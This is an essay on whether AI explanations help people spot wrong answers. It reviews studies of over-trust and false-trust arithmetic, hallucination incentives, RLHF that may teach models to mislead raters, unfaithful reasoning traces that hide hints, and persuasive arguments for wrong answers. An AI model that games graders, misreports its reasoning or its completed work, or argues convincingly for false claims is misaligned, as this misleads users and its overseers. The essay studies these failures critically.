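The best-known experiment on what makes explanations satisfying comes from *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, which Deena Weisberg and colleagues published in 2008. They gave participants descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation, and some of the explanations included an irrelevant statement about the brain. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view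 and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know than when judging what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. The irrelevant statement was that brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe.

Weisberg and colleagues ran the experiment with 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. The irrelevant brain statement made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when it was added. The students' result is the most relevant to less experienced professionals, since the students knew some neuroscience and still rated bad explanations higher with the statement, though the group was small.

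Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect but suggest it is smaller. Adding a statement about the brain also makes an explanation longer, so length might have been the cause. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that length and neuroscience independently raised satisfaction. A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants found a mild effect, which was stronger on people's satisfaction or sense of understanding than on how convincing they found the material. These experiments may therefore overstate how much adding neuroscience changes what people accept.

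Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered online version with 430 people, ranging from some without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience (*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*). Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. They also reported 15 years of results from a lecture course in Göttingen, where 887 students had each rated one explanation of the finding that people overestimate what others know. In these classroom results, the brain statement hardly changed ratings of the bad explanation and lowered ratings of the good one.

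The quality of an explanation mattered surprisingly little. On a scale from −3 to +3, the online participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20. Some of the experts gave the highest rating to explanations that explained nothing. Experts did better in Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, which recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, those experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66.

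Expertise in a different field probably gives a reader little protection. *Generics in science communication* compared how people read sweeping statements of psychological and biomedical findings. Psychologists and biomedical researchers took the statements to apply less widely than laypeople did, but engineers, natural scientists and humanities scholars did not differ significantly from laypeople.

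None of this research on irrelevant neuroscience used text from a language model, and its bad explanations just repeated what they were supposed to explain, which anyone could notice without knowing neuroscience. The false claim that clarithromycin speeds up the breakdown of simvastatin is coherent and not circular. Readers need to know the pharmacology, or look it up, to have a good reason to reject the claim, so those without that knowledge would presumably do worse than the people in these experiments.

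### How little a reader's scrutiny adds

Readers are poor at telling right explanations from wrong ones, but a short calculation suggests that they can still reasonably trust a chatbot when the model is accurate.

Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right. Let a be the share of right answers that the reader accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts, which is the false acceptance rate. Of all the model's answers, the reader accepts a share pa that are right and a share (1 − p)b that are wrong. Dividing the wrong part by the total gives false trust:

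false trust = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

An experiment by Palod and colleagues gives realistic values for a and b. High-school graduates judged answers to hard exam problems, each with a written justification. They accepted 75% of the right answers, so a = 0.75. Half the answers were wrong, and the participants judged 58.3% of all answers correctly, which means they accepted 58.4% of the wrong ones, so b = 0.584.

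With p = 0.5, as in the experiment, false trust is 0.292 / (0.375 + 0.292), or about 44%. With p = 0.95 it is 0.0292 / (0.7125 + 0.0292), or about 3.9%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have a false trust of 1 − p, which is 50% in the first case and 5% in the second. The table extends this to other levels of accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | False trust if the reader accepts everything | False trust with scrutiny | Wrong answers caught per 1,000 | Right answers rejected per 1,000 |
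|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 208 | 125 |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 83 | 200 |
| 95% | 5% | 3.9% | 21 | 238 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.8% | 4 | 248 |

Among accepted answers, the odds of a wrong one are (1 − p)/p multiplied by b/a, where the first factor depends only on the model and the second only on the reader. Here b/a is 0.78, so the reader's scrutiny cuts the odds of error by 22% however good the model is, while raising the model's accuracy from 50% to 95% cuts them by 95%.

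At 95% accuracy, about 92% of the answers this reader rejects are right. Rejecting them makes sense only if the reader has a more reliable source, and a layperson's own guess about a drug interaction is not right 92% of the time. *Too humble for words* makes a similar complaint about experiments that make people less sure of their views on public policy. Their confidence falls even where those views rest on reliable expert testimony, so they lose some of what they know.

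This is the strongest case for trusting an accurate model, and it fits Hardwig's argument well. The reader accepts the answer because the source is usually right and her alternatives are worse, and the explanation adds very little to those reasons.

The values of a and b may not hold for other readers and models. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model from 2025, and the researchers chose a set in which half were wrong. People who know that a model is nearly always right will probably accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. The errors that remain in a better model may also be harder to spot, which would raise b towards a. If the two became equal, reading the explanation would not reduce false trust.

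Checking an answer independently removes far more error than reading its explanation does. Suppose the trainee looks up the drugs in a reference work, which catches 90% of wrong answers and leads her to reject only 2% of right ones. If the model is 95% accurate, her false trust falls from 5% to about 0.5%.

### When a good average is not enough

So accepting the answers of an accurate model can be sensible on average, even for someone who cannot check any of them, but it is not safe when a single error could cause serious harm. A pharmacist who acts on 20 answers a day from a model that is right 99% of the time will act on a wrong one about once every five working days. If it concerns a dose, a patient may come to harm. Rejecting 11 right answers for every wrong one caught is well worth it to prevent that harm, but scrutiny like that in the experiment would still miss more than half of the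 wrong doses.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of answers a piece of work depends on. In an encryption feature, for example, one mistake may be enough to expose every message. If a developer builds the feature from 14 explanations, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 14 are right is only 49%.

An average can also hide where the errors are. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 questions are routine and the model gets 9 of them wrong, while the other 100 are hard and it gets 41 of those wrong. It is right 95% of the time, but someone who accepts its answer to a hard question has a 41% chance of being wrong. Scrutiny like that in the experiment would lower this to about 35%. An expert would often recognise that the question is hard and look more closely, but a beginner may not realise it. Professionals are also probably more likely to consult a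 chatbot about cases they find difficult than about routine ones.

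## How training produces convincing explanations, right or wrong

When a chatbot is likely to get a question wrong, it often gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it does not know, and its explanation is as polished as any other. The way developers train and test models can reward both guessing and polished explanations.

### Why models guess

Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it to answer questions well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model that has completed only this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a 2025 model, for Kalai's birthday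 and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

Their proof links writing true statements to recognising them. It uses a hypothetical test in which half the statements are true and half are false, and a statement is classified as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The share of false statements in the model's own writing is at least about twice the share of test statements it misclassifies. The factor of two comes from the test's even split. The bound assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones, as with the 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, and that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

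Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right dose of a drug. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores 0.3 points on average, so the model does better by guessing however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

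| Chance of being right | Average score for guessing, no penalty | Average score for guessing, 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 3, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and the newer model −56. A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both. Someone who accepted every answer o4-mini gave would be wrong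 76% of the time, compared with 54% for the newer model.

Benchmarks influence models only because developers want high scores on them. The newer model's results suggest that a developer can avoid many errors by giving up a little accuracy. Letting models search the web reduces errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

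Developers train many reasoning models by rewarding them when the final answer matches a known one. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this favours guessing an answer and then verifying it, because a correct guess gets the same reward as a derivation, while giving up gets none. If so, a solution that looks like a derivation may be an argument the model built around a guess.

### When the people rating answers cannot check them

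Many questions have no answer key, so developers also train models on human judgments. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes the three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.
3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

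A rater can pick the better of two answers without knowing whether either is true. According to *The Polite Liar*, raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one that hedges, because the confident one seems more complete. The reward model learns this preference and passes it on to the language model.

Raters' preferences may also be weak. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. But careless choices alone may not do much damage. In Wu's tests, the reward signal fell by half only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. Unlike a preference that most raters share, random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

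In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects people's ability to spot errors, using two small models that are now long out of date. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. The other model wrote Python programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

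The table shows results for three training set-ups. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the before and after rates cover the same questions.

| Task | What the training rewarded | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF | Change in share of all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
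| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

After training, the models' true accuracy barely changed, but the reading model invented more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself when arguing for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the slips people usually look for. One wrong program passed all four tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

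*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, December 2025) casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases during training. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The original paper mentioned neither limit. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one of the two reading set-ups and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy.

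Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Their criticism of the programming task is milder, since the code cut off about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues' own side experiment supports the criticism. When they rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and people's false acceptance rate rose much less.

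The original result is therefore better evidence about what can happen when the grader cannot check an answer than about RLHF in general. A reward model that never sees the passage is much like a rater who compares two accounts of a drug interaction without knowing any pharmacology. Neither study measured how often this happens in commercial training. Even when the grader cannot check, the effect may depend on the model. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose.

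Replacing the human rater with an AI does not necessarily help. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained against an AI grader increasingly stated that its replies met the marking criteria, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. The grader sometimes gave these replies high scores. Scores fell when the grader had to quote the text that met each criterion.

### Explanations that leave out what influenced the answer

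Even a long explanation from a model may leave out what decided its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download and run. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, an AI judge checked whether its reasoning trace acknowledged the hint.

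The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They did so in 79.4% of cases when the hint came from the answer key, 53.9% when it came from the professor, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. A different procedure on the same data gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

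Users often see only the final answer, which contains even less. By a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, found that the trace mentioned the hint and the answer did not in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. Young suggests that models suppress the admission. A simpler possibility is that a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. In both cases, the reader misses the information.

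The professor hint is the closest to ordinary use. The trainee pharmacist might write that a senior colleague thinks simvastatin and clarithromycin are fine together, and ask whether that is right. The chatbot may agree because of the colleague's opinion but give a pharmacological reason, in which case its answer is not an independent second opinion. In Young's experiment, the professor's opinion moved models to the wrong answer in about a third of runs. Current commercial models may well do better, since Young tested open models from early 2026 or before, some of them quite small.

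Models also give unfaithful explanations when nobody plants a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one of its two explanations must then defend a false answer.

Researchers can sometimes trace the computation inside a model and compare it with the model's explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written solution looked like an ordinary calculation, but internally the model had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 as an intermediate value because it would lead to 4. The review also describes a case in which the written steps contain an error but the model still reaches the right answer. A student who followed those steps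 would get the wrong answer.

A false account of the reasoning and a wrong answer are different faults. They occur together in Young's experiment because every hint pointed to a wrong answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) did not find a consistent link between how faithful the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct, but it did find that less faithful answers tended to come with more uncertainty in the model's probabilities, which a chatbot user normally cannot see. So even a reader who knew that an explanation was unfaithful would have little reason to conclude that the answer was wrong.

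### Arguing for an answer the user supplies

Users often ask a chatbot to support a conclusion they have already reached. A developer who asks why a colleague's protocol is secure has assumed that it is, and the chatbot may accept the assumption and supply reasons.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, tested how well models argue for wrong answers. For each of 500 commonsense questions, they picked a wrong answer that was only slightly worse than the right one and told models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. Online workers rated how convincing the answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

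The increases were statistically significant, but the last two were tiny. The "before" ratings, given to the same answers without any explanation, differed by up to 0.78 between the three groups, which is more than the largest increase. Ajwani and colleagues also report that the raters agreed poorly with one another. The experiment is better evidence that models from 2023 would readily write such arguments than that the arguments changed many minds.

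It also shows how the arguments worked. In one problem, the first sentence describes two boys throwing pebbles from a path into a body of water, and the second describes two boys throwing pebbles into water. The second plainly follows from the first. GPT-4, told to argue that it neither follows nor is ruled out, wrote that the second sentence was accurate but not a complete summary of the first. That is true, but it answers a different question. An AI classifier found this kind of reframing in over 90% of the explanations for such problems. In the commonsense questions, it often found explanations that cited only the facts in their favour. Checking each sentence would not expose either tactic, because every sentence can be true.

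The confident tone is to be expected, because the models were instructed to write a strong argument and not to admit that another answer was possible. A user who only asks why something is true puts much less pressure on the model, and a good current model may correct a false assumption in the question.

### Confident wording

A model could help its readers by sounding sure only when it is likely to be right. Vempala (2025), who co-wrote the hallucination paper, argues in a talk of the same title that the later stages of training damage this match between confidence and accuracy, because tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

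*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) studied how three models from 2024 expressed confidence in five languages. The models answered 7,494 exam questions in each language and were told to include a phrase showing how sure they were. On average, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, such as those starting "I am 100% sure", were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or not, so readers could learn almost nothing from their wording about whether an answer was right.

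In a second experiment, people fluent in English and one other language saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. Because they never saw the model's answer, they are a fair stand-in for readers who lack the knowledge to check one. The last column multiplies the two before it to estimate how often a strongly worded answer would be both wrong and relied on.

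| Language | Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Strongly worded replies people relied on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The estimate is rough because it combines errors on exam questions with people's reliance on answers to geography trivia. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual readers relied more on hedged replies in Japanese. A phrase like "I think" is so common in Japanese that readers apparently take it as politeness rather than a warning.

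Removing words like "definitely" would probably not help much, because a plain statement such as "clarithromycin speeds up the breakdown of simvastatin" already sounds confident. Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely say how sure they are unless asked, and that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones.

### Fewer errors, and whether they are harder to spot

Newer models generally make fewer errors, but the error rate doesn't fall with every release. According to OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine, 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies had at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Only 0.8% of GPT-5.2's individual claims were wrong, but a reply contains many claims, so longer explanations are more likely to contain an error.

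The results for the 2026 models are similarly mixed. OpenAI measured a hallucination rate about two thirds lower with GPT-6 Astra, and according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the model was much less likely than its predecessor to claim to have completed work it had not done. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and Anthropic found that it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score after allowing for the wrong answers was slightly lower than Mythos 5's.

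How readily a model declines to answer still varies a lot between companies. karozieminski's *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* gives hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience benchmark of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all from the first half of 2026. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. By the same measure, the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA would have scored 99% and 33%, although they got nearly the same number of questions right.

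A model that often declines to answer can still be wrong fairly often when it does answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was unsure on 55.2% of the questions in a hard multilingual test and wrong on 12.1%. If it got the remaining questions right, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong.

The errors that remain may be harder to spot, because developers and raters can find and remove obvious errors more easily. The hallucination rates above cannot test this, because they don't measure whether a reader would notice an error. Wen and colleagues found that wrong answers became more convincing, but their models did not become more accurate, and faults in their set-up make it risky to generalise from the results. For current models, the idea is plausible but unproven.

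Even if it is true, readers may accept fewer wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 60 wrong answers per 1,000, half of them obvious, and a reader accepts 20% of the obvious ones and 90% of the subtle ones. The reader accepts 33 of the 60, a false acceptance rate of 55%. If a better model gives only 5 obvious and 20 subtle wrong answers, the false acceptance rate rises to 76%, but the reader accepts only 19 wrong answers.

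There is also a limit to how much harder errors can become to spot, because readers can at most accept all of them. The high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted about 58% of wrong answers. If a new model makes less than 58% as many errors on the same questions, readers like these will accept fewer wrong answers than before, even if they catch none. GPT-6 Astra's errors fell by two thirds, which is more than enough. The calculation no longer holds if people respond to better models by asking harder questions or using the answers where a mistake would do more harm.

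## Experiments in which people judged answers they could not check

Testing whether explanations help people spot wrong answers requires questions that participants can follow but not solve, and a comparison group that sees the answers without any explanation. The study by Palod and colleagues, which supplied the acceptance rates for the earlier calculation of false trust, had both. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $3 plus $0.25 per correct judgment.

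There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the problem and the model's answer. The others also saw one of these:

- the reasoning trace that the model wrote before it answered
- a short summary of the trace, like the ones commercial chatbots display
- a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

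| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

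The paper's appendix gives different figures for correct judgments in four of the groups, such as 53.1% for the answer-only group, but the differences are too small to matter here.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that people accept more answers after reading them, whether or not the answers are right. The table supports "persuasive" better than "not informative". People did accept more answers when they saw a trace or a post-hoc explanation, but most of the extra answers were right. Across the groups that saw a trace, a summary or a post-hoc explanation, people accepted 72% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% in the answer-only group.

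The answer-only group had the highest false trust and did barely better than chance, so the explanations seem to have carried some information. Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanation brought false trust below that group's level, but in their results all four kinds of text did. The post-hoc explanation fits their description best, since it alone raised acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 58.0%.

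The two-sided explanation had the lowest false trust and tied with the trace for the most correct judgments, but its lead is small. The percentages imply that the answer-only and two-sided groups each accepted 110 answers. Of these, 52 (47.3%) were wrong in the answer-only group and 45 (40.9%) in the two-sided group, a difference of seven answers.

The significance tests don't address the main claim either, because they compare each group with the two-sided group and never compare a one-sided explanation with no explanation. Two of the 12 comparisons of people's judgments reached the usual 5% threshold. People who saw only the answer judged less accurately than those with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time). People with the post-hoc explanation accepted more wrong answers than those with the two-sided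 one (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running 12 tests.

One can roughly test the missing comparison from the published counts by ignoring that each person judged several answers. People accepted right answers more often with the trace and with the post-hoc explanation, but both results are borderline (p of about 0.03 and 0.04, respectively). There is no sign of a difference for wrong answers, though a much larger experiment could still find one.

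### People who could not solve the problem

Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct judgments, with false trust in brackets.

| What people saw | Already knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
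| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Post-hoc explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

The post-hoc explanation was almost useless to people who could not solve the problem. They judged 51.2% of the answers correctly, and more than half of the answers they accepted were wrong. This is the study's best support for the claim that explanations persuade without informing, and it concerns the readers who most need help. The full trace helped them slightly more than the two-sided explanation did, but users of commercial chatbots rarely see a full trace.

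People who thought they might solve the problem with more time are perhaps closer to less experienced professionals. They did best with the two-sided explanation, and every kind of text was better than the answer alone. Of the texts, the summary helped them least, and unfortunately that is the form chatbots often show.

Some of these figures come from very few judgments. The 61.5% in the first column, for example, could be 8 correct judgments out of 13, or 16 out of 26. That is too few to conclude that two-sided explanations confuse people who already know the answer.

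It is also unclear why a two-sided explanation would help. The paper gives an example for a calculus problem that the model had solved correctly. The reasons against the answer list possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, but don't identify any in the solution. Perhaps the reasons against a wrong answer tend to be more specific, and readers notice the difference. Or reading reasons against an answer may remind them that it could be wrong.

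### What makes an explanation convincing

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the post-hoc explanations, which a different model had written without access to the trace, and for 56.5% of the traces. They had accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. Their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they did not.

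People were asked whether the reasoning was helpful after they had judged the answer, so those who had already decided that an answer was wrong may have called the reasoning unhelpful for that reason. The result therefore does not establish that a helpful-seeming trace makes people less critical.

The length of an explanation also affects how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and concerned either trivia or exam subjects that most participants had not studied. The researchers also recorded the probability that each model assigned to its own answer.

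For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it to readers. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

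Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations for the same answers. People were more confident in an answer with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words, than in one with an explanation of 24 to 34 words. They were least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase expressing a degree of certainty. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none.

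Phrases such as "I am not sure" considerably lowered people's confidence in an answer. To estimate the effect of matching such phrases to the model's own probability for its answer, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two already matched. People's confidence then followed the model's accuracy more closely. However, the researchers were reanalyzing existing ratings, and nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that matched its phrases to its probabilities.

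Telling a model to sound unsure can also lead it to give bad reasons for doubt. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity afterwards. When told to express doubt, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions.

For the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the model was right in 39% of cases, less often than usual, so their doubts were reasonable. However, their own answers were right in only 33% of those cases.

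### Good logic and false statements

A reader without expertise can check whether an explanation's conclusion follows from its statements. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how much this matters. In their experiment, 589 people each judged 20 news headlines with the help of an AI system that labelled them true or false. Adding an explanation to a wrong label increased people's belief in false headlines and reduced their belief in true ones, compared with the wrong label alone. These deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. This may be because people who are already right have less to change when the AI agrees with them.

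Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when their logic was invalid. The trainee pharmacist could reject "clarithromycin is an antibiotic, so it speeds up the breakdown of simvastatin" without knowing any pharmacology, because the conclusion does not follow from the premise. But she could not use logic to reject "clarithromycin speeds up the breakdown of simvastatin, so the patient gets too little of it", because the conclusion follows and the only fault is a false premise about an enzyme. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, which should help with the first kind of error but not the second.

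*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that among its 1,192 participants, those who tended to reflect before answering were not necessarily safer from deceptive explanations. That makes sense if what they lacked was knowledge of the facts.

Readers can judge most headlines at least partly by common sense, but medical advice is harder to judge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that laypeople rated weak AI answers about as highly as doctors' replies. The questions and the doctors' replies came from HealthTap, a website where patients ask doctors questions, and the AI answers came from GPT-3, a 2020 model. Four doctors graded 150 of the AI answers and placed 44% in a low-accuracy group.

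In the main comparison, 96 people each read ten questions and a reply to each, without knowing who had written the replies. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' replies. Asked to imagine themselves as the patient, they rated their willingness to follow the advice at 4.00, 3.85 and 3.68 out of 5, in the same order. The differences between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' replies were not statistically significant.

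These results are less alarming than the paper's title. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three of the four doctors marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so some of these answers may have been only incomplete. The graders also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. In a later comparison, doctors who knew this gave the AI answers lower ratings, while doctors who did not know found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the HealthTap physicians.

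The doctors' replies were also a poor standard for comparison. Some were hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than even the low-accuracy AI answers (3.97 against 4.48 out of 5). The participants may therefore have been rewarding clear writing. That is still a problem for patients if the clearer answer is wrong, but the result is weak evidence that people trust bad AI advice as much as good medical advice.

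### Following the chatbot instead of thinking

In the experiments described so far, participants had no choice about seeing an AI's answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to consult a chatbot while solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known of these puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers gave the chatbot, GPT-4o, hidden instructions to present either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a brief justification.

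In the first of three experiments, which had 359 participants, people with access to a chatbot consulted it on about half the puzzles. They followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they ignored it. They were also more confident (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

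Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer accepted it 73.2% of the time. The name is probably too strong. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong, and these puzzles are famous for leading people to one particular wrong answer, so some participants would have given it without the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

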